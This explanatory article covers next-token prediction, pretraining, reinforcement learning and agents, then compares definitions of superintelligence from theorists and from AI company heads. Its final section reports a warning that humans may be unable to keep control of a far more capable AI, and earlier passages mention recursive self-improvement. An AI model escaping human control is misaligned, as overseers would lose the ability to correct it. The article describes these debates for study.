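# Superintelligence and large language models: definitions, intuition, reasoning and human professionals

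## How today's language models are built, and where the word superintelligence comes in

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across virtually all intellectual tasks. People have talked about machines with general intelligence for at least as long as AI research has existed, but for most of that time nobody had much idea how to build one. The debate now centres on large language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous body of text and produce new text one small piece at a time. The strongest public models of December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the top three in the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

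The debate about superintelligence involves two main questions. The first is what the word means, including whom a system must be smarter than and at which tasks. The second is whether a system can surpass human intuition and reasoning by learning from human writing or from trial and error. Believers and sceptics often answer the second question with different ideas of what a language model is, and some of those ideas fit the models of 2020 better than those of 2026.

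### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes to a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens: "I", "'ve", "never", "tick", "led", "an", "ech", "id", "na" and "!". In next-token prediction, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. After "I've never tickled an", many tokens could come next, including "elephant", "octopus" and "adult", so a model might give "ech" a probability of one in a thousand. After "ech", hardly anything but "id" can follow. The probabilities below are made up, but the pattern is typical.

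| Text so far | True next token | Probability the model gives it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I've never tickled an | ech | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| I've never tickled an ech | id | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| I've never tickled an echid | na | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| I've never tickled an echidna | ! | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The last column is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. It is minus the (natural) logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss climbs without limit as the probability nears zero. The four losses add up to 9.27, which is also minus the logarithm of the probability of the four tokens taken together, because logarithms turn products into sums. For a text of tokens t₁ to tₙ and a model with parameters θ, the general formula is

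loss = −Σ log p_θ(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the text.

Training changes only the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. They start out random, so at first every token is about equally likely. The training program takes a batch of text, computes the average loss, works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and moves every parameter a tiny step in that direction. This procedure is called gradient descent. After one step on the echidna sentence, the probability of "ech" might rise from 0.001 to 0.0012, which would lower its loss from 6.91 to 6.73. Nobody writes a rule about echidnas into the model. Because the same parameters produce every prediction, the step also slightly shifts the probabilities after "I once stroked an".

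Counting which words follow which would be simpler. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon generated a rough imitation of English by opening a book at random, reading until he found the word he had just written, and copying down the next one. That works for pairs of words but fails for anything much longer. When Williamson wrote his notes, a Google search found no page with the words "tickled an echidna", so a table of counts would give the sentence a probability of zero. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, avoids this problem by turning each token into a long list of numbers and passing the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a token's list picks up information from the tokens before it. A final step turns the result into probabilities. The network can therefore apply what it learned about tickling and about animals from other sentences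 to a sentence that appears nowhere in its training text.

Williamson shows how a small transformer continues "To be or not" at several points in its training on Shakespeare. After 200 steps, it produces scrambled letters. After 1,000, it produces English words and a speaker's name in capitals. After 2,400, it continues with "to be some of you shall know", which sounds like Shakespeare but doesn't make much sense.

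In large models the improvement is regular enough to forecast. If N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text, the loss after training roughly follows

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

with constants A, B, α and β that researchers fit to measurements. More parameters and more text shrink the last two terms, at a diminishing rate. L∞ stays where it is. It is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains for even a perfect predictor, since nobody could have been sure that the sentence was going to be about an echidna. Williamson thinks these scaling laws explain much of the investment in AI over the past five years, though theorists have little idea why they hold. What they forecast is a closer match to the training text. Whether a closer match amounts to more intelligence is a separate question, and a disputed one.

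### From base model to assistant

This first stage, called pretraining, uses a very large body of mostly human text and produces a base model. Williamson likens a base model to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, as prone to insults, lies and gibberish as the part of the internet it learned from. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce four more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

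The next step is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on examples of requests followed by good replies. The loss is the same as before, so the model is still learning to imitate text, but it now imitates a helpful respondent instead of the web at large. Developers often then use preference optimisation, in which people or other models compare pairs of replies and training raises the probability of the one judged better.

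In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of copying examples. It usually makes many attempts at each task. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the tokens of the well-rewarded attempts more likely. If a model writes sixteen programs for the same exercise and three pass the tests, the update makes those three more likely, even if no human programmer ever wrote anything like them. A reward that a program can compute, for example by running tests on code or checking a formal proof, is called a verifiable reward. This training can continue for as long as the developer has suitable tasks and computing power.

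Leading laboratories keep most details of these later stages private, as Williamson notes, but the outline is public. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model, a forerunner of GPT-6.2 Astra, to years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the work of making a model's conduct match what its developers intend). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, write in their report *From AGI to ASI* that over the previous year the later stages began to match and then exceed pretraining in the computation they use.

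### Reasoning at test time, tools and agents

A model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so conversations with users do not change them. The amount of computation used for a particular answer, called test-time compute, can still vary. It is most commonly used for written reasoning. Before answering, the model writes out intermediate steps, tries an approach, checks the result, and may start again. Each new token is predicted from the text so far, including this reasoning, so the model can still use a result from the first page on the tenth. Written reasoning helps largely because reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers.

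Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives an average output of 62,000 tokens per task for the Google model, about the length of a short novel, and 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, which had the same overall score. Gemini 4 Neon takes around 21 minutes per task. Developers usually let users choose how much effort a model uses, and more effort tends to improve results, but not reliably. On Artificial Analysis' overall index, Neon scored 61 at the "xhigh" setting and about a point less at "high", which cost much less. On GDP.pdf, one of the index's tests of office-type work, Neon scored 28.0% at "xhigh" and 33.4% at "high".

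Language models use tools through the same stream of text. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, came with web search, file search, Python execution and calls to outside functions. An agent is a model that repeats this loop many times while working toward a goal, using each result to help choose its next action.

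Testing has shifted towards agents too. The index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October includes seventy scientific research tasks done at a computer's command line, and coding tasks judged by whether a software project's maintainer would accept the change. Genewein and colleagues give an example of what the loop can achieve over a long run: the conversion of Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

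### What "it only predicts the next word" leaves out

A 2026 language model still produces any kind of text by computing a probability for every possible token, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Sceptics often say that a language model only predicts the next word, which describes this output step correctly, apart from the difference between words and tokens. The phrase also describes pretraining and instruction tuning, but not reinforcement learning.

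The omission matters because reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities mean. In a base model, the 0.001 for "ech" estimates how often human writers would continue that way. After reinforcement learning, a probability also reflects which continuations tended to earn reward, so one that people rarely write can become the most likely if it earns enough. "Prediction" is then a rather loose word, since there is no existing text to compare the model's output with.

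The later stages in the comparison by Genewein and colleagues include further training on carefully chosen data as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show what share of the computation went to trial and error alone. The amount of computation is also a poor guide to where an ability comes from. A stage of practice could use more computation than pretraining and still mostly sharpen abilities the model gained in pretraining. So the slogan is out of date as a description, but the worry behind it, that human text limits what models can do, could still be correct.

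### Narrow systems, AGI and superintelligence

Machines surpassed the best humans at some tasks years ago, but nobody called them superintelligent. A narrow superhuman system outperforms people in a single domain, as AlphaZero does in board games such as chess and Go and AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes proteins fold into. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as one person across most intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds human ability across almost all of them. Authors differ on whether to compare it with a typical person, the best expert or a large organisation.

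Language models are hard to place on this scale because they can do many kinds of tasks but do some much better than others. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so the first AGI will be well above human level at many things. They also report fairly broad agreement that the current approach falls short of AGI. The missing capabilities they name include continual learning, which means learning beyond the point where a model's parameters are normally frozen, and robust decision-making in interactive settings. Others see a smaller gap. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

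The test results can fairly be called jagged. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Fable 5.2, and first in scientific research tasks for agents. But the model was no better than its predecessor as a coding agent, and it guessed on 59% of the factual questions it did not know the answer to. The top ranking also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but call it bad at software engineering.

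Scores like these come from tasks designed as tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the actual work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. None met the standard Epoch applies to its employees, including the two models that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

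## Definitions from theory: smarter than whom, at what, and by how much

Epoch AI compared models with its own employees. Theorists of superintelligence have mostly used more capable comparison groups, from the cleverest person in each field to everyone in a field combined, and one influential definition doesn't compare systems with people at all. A system could therefore be superintelligent by one definition and fall well short of another.

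### Good's machine and Bostrom's intellect

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the earliest of the main definitions. His paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, reached its final form in May 1964 and was published the following year, according to *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces his note on the text. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is with any individual, including the best in each field, so a machine that outdid every mathematician but wrote worse fiction than one good novelist would not qualify. Because designing machines is also an intellectual activity, Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, which would set off an "intelligence explosion".

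Good compared the machine with individual people, but he did not require it to be a single machine. He had already imagined machines working together (Good, 1962), and thought that with close enough communication between them, the choice between calling them one machine and calling them several would be "a matter of definition". This matters more now that a company can run many copies of the same language model.

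The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two slightly different definitions. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, says that a superintelligence greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions allow a few exceptions, which Good's "all" does not. The later one does not mention the best brains, so it is less clear whom the machine has to beat. Someone also has to decide which domains are of interest.

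The book also describes three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. In a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints, Bostrom writes that a mind running a million times faster than ours would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (just under nine hours). At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap while a dropped teacup fell to the carpet, since a fall of one metre would seem to last about 75 minutes.

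A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of anything that exists now. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that it does best on work that splits into parts. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel will find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups also spend effort on communication. According to the summary, a fast mind can therefore do at least as well as a comparable group at almost anything, though groups often bring a wider range of knowledge and approaches.

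*Quality superintelligence*, a short encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing it to the difference between people and other animals. For example, nobody expects chimpanzees to prove a theorem, however many there are and however long they have.

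### DeepMind's levels and its higher bar

Researchers who wanted to track progress needed something easier to measure. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as *Levels of AGI*, replaced the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by generality (narrow or general) and performance (five levels above "no AI").

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples in the paper |
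|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

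Morris and colleagues call a general system that reaches level 5 an artificial superintelligence. A system's rating depends on the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise it. They rated the best language models of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because the models wrote short essays at the Competent level but were only at the Emerging level on most tasks.

The phrase "skilled adults" makes the levels more demanding than they look. The paper compares a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, its legal work would be compared with lawyers' work and its diagnoses with doctors'. A Competent AGI would then match the median practitioner in most fields, which no single person does. Level 5 requires a smaller margin than Good's definition, since a system has to outperform everyone but not by much.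 It might also have skills that no person has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to test and how many a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a performance definition is only as general as its set of tasks, and that whoever claims a system is general gets to choose them. It calls this the decisive weakness of such definitions. Morris and colleagues have a partial answer. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and they would reject a claim once someone finds tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, but they did not build the benchmark. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object instead that generality comes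 in degrees. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) they propose several levels of it, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, presents their scale as a correction to the choice between narrow and general.

Genewein and colleagues reuse the Competent level as their definition of AGI but require much more of a superintelligence. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It must also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more, so it would have at most one year to outdo 30,000 experts who had put in 300,000 years of work between them. It must do this on virtually every kind of task people care about, and on problems where a lone genius would do better than a committee, it must outperform the genius.

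Nobody can run this contest, so the closest available substitute would be to compare a machine's results with what real research fields have achieved in a decade. Real fields are easier to beat, because they coordinate badly. Genewein and colleagues intend the bar to illustrate a clear step above AGI. They accept that a system that performs at expert level, but no better, across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between their two definitions.

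### A score without people in it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both now among the co-authors of that report, had earlier tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. Their informal idea was the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns it into a formula, now known as the Legg-Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

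The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent. Given everything it has observed, done and earned so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. Given the same history, it assigns probabilities to the next observation and the next reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
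- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its average performance with simpler environments weighted more.

Almost any task fits this framework. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the player guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

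The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but someone who answered 58 would seem to have missed the simpler pattern.

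A toy example with three environments shows how the score works and where it is fragile. It compares a specialist that is perfect in one environment and useless in the other two with a generalist that is fairly good in all three.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
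| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist wins narrowly. If the shortest program for B takes three bits instead of two on a different reference machine, the weights become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist drops to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and loses, even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter's defence is that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator from one machine to the other, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. This defence works well for very complex environments, where a few bits are a small part of the total. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten bits can change the weight by a factor of 1,024, and agents with similar scores may well swap ranks. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine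 may matter in practice.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score on this measure, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only records which action has brought the best reward after each observation. They don't know how a person would score, but suspect the score might not be very high, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Legg told the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005) that the aim was a broader concept of intelligence, with human intelligence as one specific case.

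The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, with prior probability 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across all possible futures. It therefore explores, accepting a small loss now when an experiment may lead to more reward later.

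No computer can run AIXI. No program can work out K for every environment, and even if one could, considering all possible futures would take far too much computation. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. AIXI is also the best only on average. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one banknote after another and hands it over whenever the player says "yes", but will shoot the player for saying "yes" in the thirteenth round. An intelligent player would learn to say "yes" and be shot in that round, while one who never noticed the pattern might survive.

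AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is with a model's design and training procedure, not with a trained model such as Claude Fable 5.2. A trained model can be fairly compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. Nobody can compute the score of a real system, only estimate it from a sample of environments. Genewein and colleagues use the score to support the idea that intelligence continues well past the human level, but they describe the threshold for superintelligence in terms of experts and years.

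### If abilities are uneven, is there a level to pass?

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI will combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same domain. It accepts that general intelligence exists, but argues that it cannot be reduced to a single linear quantity without arbitrary choices. The toy example, where one extra bit reversed the ranking, illustrates this. The writer Kevin Kelly goes further, arguing in an essay that The New Atlantis summarises that intelligence has many dimensions and "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept.

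An agent that scores 0.7 in all three environments beats the generalist that scores 0.6 in each, whatever the weights. Weights affect the ranking only when each agent outscores the other in at least one environment. The definitions from Good, Bostrom and both DeepMind papers require a lead almost everywhere, so they can mostly do without a single scale. But phrases like "virtually all tasks" still require someone to decide how to count tasks and which exceptions are minor. These definitions could also exclude a system that transforms medicine or law but has a few persistent weaknesses.

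### The moving human standard

People with better tools and education can do more, so a definition relative to humans sets a standard that changes over time. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010, because they think ten years is not enough for such a group to build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

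Fixing the tools that people may use in the comparison keeps the threshold constant but makes it less useful for practical decisions. Morris and colleagues argue that the most informative safety comparison for self-driving cars is with drivers who have modern safety aids, because those are the drivers the cars would replace. The same applies to a hospital choosing between an AI system and its doctors, who will be using current software and probably AI.

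Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that lets people use any tool, including the AI itself. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. Suppose, for illustration, that a large group of experts scores 60 on some broad test, the system scores 90, and the two together score 97. The system beats the experts, but they still add seven points to its score, so it is not superintelligent under this definition.

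The report sets this definition aside for two reasons. The bar is higher, possibly much higher if people can keep amplifying their abilities with AI, and the name could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no thinking to a system's work, they would still have to direct it towards results that they find useful and worthwhile. Neither reason shows that the definition is wrong, because a high bar can still be clear and the second reason is mainly an objection to the word "obsolescence". For someone whose job is at stake, whether a human adds anything is arguably a better question than whether the machine could beat a research field from 2010.

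### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) objects to the "how much" in these definitions. Brock relies on the psychologist Joel Michell's 1997 argument that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be both ordered and added. Length passes this test because two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. Nobody has shown that intelligence passes it. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to a reference group, on a scale without a zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70. Brock compares the IQ scale to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which but doesn't measure how much harder one is than another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

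Brock acknowledges a serious counterargument based on the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored well on quite different ones. The blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* similarly argues that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is true even if strength has no single essence, and the post proposes using "intelligence" in the same way. This works well for people but is less reliable for AI, whose strengths and weaknesses don't go together as they do in people, so a high score on one test is weaker evidence about the next.

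Others concede Brock's main point but think little depends on it. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns about superintelligence, answers no but maintains that there are still levels AI hasn't reached. The Mohs scale supports this reply, because one can know that diamond scratches every other mineral on the scale without knowing how much harder it is.

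So Brock's objection counts against claims about amounts, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's, which Brock quotes and which places successive models at school grades and extends the line to AGI. It counts much less against Morris and colleagues, whose percentiles are only rankings. Genewein and colleagues largely avoid it by expressing their margin in experts and years, which are quantities. Good's "far surpass" and Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" are more vulnerable because neither has a unit. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly complains that Bostrom's book devotes too little attention to what intelligence is. The Legg-Hutter score has a zero and is additive, but only because Legg and Hutter defined it that way, and its weights depend on the reference machine.

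### What speed and numbers could achieve alone

Suppose an AI were as good as a leading expert in every field but had no abilities that people lack, and its developers could run as many copies as they liked at ten times human speed. In one year, 30,000 copies would do 300,000 years of expert work, as much as the group in the example based on Genewein and colleagues' bar. With 100,000 copies, the AI would do far more work than the group. Whether it would also get better results depends on how well the copies coordinate and whether they make different mistakes, as a group of people would.

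| Definition | What the system must do | Could speed and numbers be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Far surpass the best individual at every intellectual activity | Probably, if a team of copies counts as one machine |
| Bostrom, speed or collective form | Greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains | Yes, by definition |
| Bostrom, quality form | Do intellectual work that people in practice cannot | No |
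| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Beat every individual on most cognitive tasks | Probably, if speed counts as performance |
| Genewein and colleagues | Beat tens of thousands of experts with ten years, in a tenth of the time | In principle, for tasks without long waits |
| Human obsolescence | Gain virtually nothing from human help | Only if the copies have every useful human ability |
| High Legg-Hutter score | Earn high reward across computable environments | Only if they lead to better choices |

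Genewein and colleagues note that experiments must run in real time if nobody can simulate them precisely enough. A superintelligence might need fewer trials of a drug, but it couldn't observe a patient's next five years in six months. Taken literally, their requirement to finish in a tenth of the time is impossible to meet for such tasks, however intelligent the system is.

The Legg-Hutter score measures the rewards an agent's actions earn, not how long the agent thinks, so speed and extra computation raise the score only if they lead to better actions. Yet AIXI gets the highest score by applying a fixed rule to an impossibly large number of hypotheses and futures. In theory, then, a better agent need not have a new way of thinking.

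More thinkers don't guarantee proportionally more progress. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* estimated, from unpublished data, that important advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Another, who worked on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable one was extremely hard. If poor organisation explains the decline, well-organised AI copies could do far better than human science has, but if the easy discoveries have run out, the copies would run into the same harder problems, only sooner.

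Only Bostrom's quality form requires abilities beyond the human range by definition. The three forms differ in what they are directly good at, but Bostrom thinks each could eventually create the others, so a fast or very numerous intellect might design one that thinks better. Human history lends this some support, since people worked out algebra and calculus with much the same brains their ancestors used for hunting.

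## What AI executives mean by superintelligence

The heads of AI companies use the word superintelligence far more often than they define it. Most of their descriptions come from speeches, essays and social media posts, and they tend to say what a superintelligence would achieve or be used for, not how capable a system must be to qualify. Their descriptions are therefore harder to test than the theorists' definitions, but they matter because these executives decide what to build and when to announce it.

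### Altman's executives and scientists

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his most concrete description of superintelligence at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that "at some point on its development curve" it would do "a better job being the CEO of a major company than any executive", including himself, and better research than the best scientists. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*, quotes him as adding that OpenAI might be only a couple of years from "early versions of true superintelligence".

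Like Good, Altman compares the machine with the best individuals, but he names two jobs instead of every intellectual activity. Running a company is a demanding standard because it involves judging people, negotiating with them, and making decisions whose results may take years to appear. But Altman weakens the standard by saying that superintelligence would reach this level at some point on its development curve, which means an early version needn't reach it. He did not say what an early version must do, so OpenAI could announce one that had never outperformed a chief executive at anything.

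Altman also forecast that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. The forecast is about total capacity, so a huge number of copies of a fairly ordinary mind could make it true. The comparison also requires a unit for measuring intellectual capacity, and nobody has one.

OpenAI has also used other standards. Its *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman wrote in 2023 with Greg Brockman, now the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, described systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It said that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The company has since written of AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they use AI themselves, which is close to the "human obsolescence" definition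 that Genewein and colleagues set aside. A system could match a corporation's output long before experts using AI had nothing to add to its work.

### Tools that people direct

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, began promoting "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. His fullest account is the August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. In it, he expects people to use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within the next few years. Everyone would have an agent that works around the clock on their health, career, finances and hobbies, and a tutor "with a PhD in every subject". He thinks superintelligence's greatest contribution will be invention, such as a new drug for a relative's illness, rather than automation.

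The essay focuses much more on who should direct superintelligence than on how capable it must be. Zuckerberg's own agent monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, and a good human assistant could do both. A tutor with a PhD in every subject would know more than any one person, but would only match a specialist in each subject. The drug is the only example that might require more than human capacity. "Personal" describes ownership, and a system could be personal without meeting any definition of superintelligence in the theoretical literature.

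Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* quotes his goal of "humanist superintelligence", advanced capabilities that "work for, in service of, people and humanity". In the essay that launched the team, Suleyman favored systems with firm limits that address particular problems over an unbounded, highly autonomous system. Medical diagnosis was one of his main examples.

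The definitions from Bostrom, Good and both DeepMind papers all require breadth, while Suleyman's largely drops this requirement. On Morris and colleagues' grid, a machine that beat every doctor at diagnosis but could do nothing else would be a narrow superhuman system, like AlphaFold. The word "humanist" adds a condition about conduct, so a system that stopped serving people would lose that label even if it remained just as capable.

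### Powerful AI, AGI and a quick learner

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mostly avoids the word "superintelligence". He prefers "powerful AI", which he described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It can use the internet and everything else available to a person working remotely. It can carry out tasks that take days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. Its developer can run millions of copies, each perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

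Amodei sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he expects to reach this point if the scaling laws hold for only another year or two. He still used the term "powerful AI" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because of its tone. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticises people who warned about AI in language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, because he thinks it provoked a backlash. His definition is easier to check than most because it lists separate abilities. In Bostrom's terms, the AI he describes combines speed and numbers with the quality of a very good human mind. The definition doesn't require any kind of thought that people lack.

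Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a high bar for AGI, a term that usually refers to a lower threshold than superintelligence. He uses it to mean a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to produce a great scientific theory. In February 2026 he suggested testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. He has also said that current systems lack continual learning and long-term planning. A system could fall short of AGI by his definition and still do things that Altman would call superintelligent. DeepMind's 2026 report sets the bar for superintelligence higher still, above the combined abilities of tens of thousands of coordinated experts.

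Text written before 1911 is a tiny fraction of what today's models train on, so failing the 1911 test might only show that the model had too little to learn from. A success would also need careful interpretation, because the training text would include Einstein's already published idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Even so, Hassabis has named a result that a system could clearly fail to produce.

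Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to build superintelligence as its first product. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected to defining advanced AI as a finished mind that already knows how to do every job, because no person is like that. He described a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows rather little but is eager and can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Copies of the system would learn different jobs and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. The combined system would be superintelligent in effect, even if nobody improved its learning method. David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher whose company wants AI to learn from its own experience, similarly emphasizes learning.

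### Smarter than everyone at everything

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the most extreme figure. In a post on X on 22 November 2026, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He posted this just after Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had guided Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

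Wang used the figure to describe a danger, so it would be unfair to treat it as his definition of superintelligence. It illustrates Brock's complaint about amounts, since "1000x smarter" has no agreed meaning. The post also seems at odds with Zuckerberg's essay, in which he expressed surprise that AI developers talk so much about doom. Both men want people to have more power over their lives and reject the idea that a machine should decide for them. But Zuckerberg writes about a tool that billions of people will direct, while Wang doubts that anyone could direct the most capable version.

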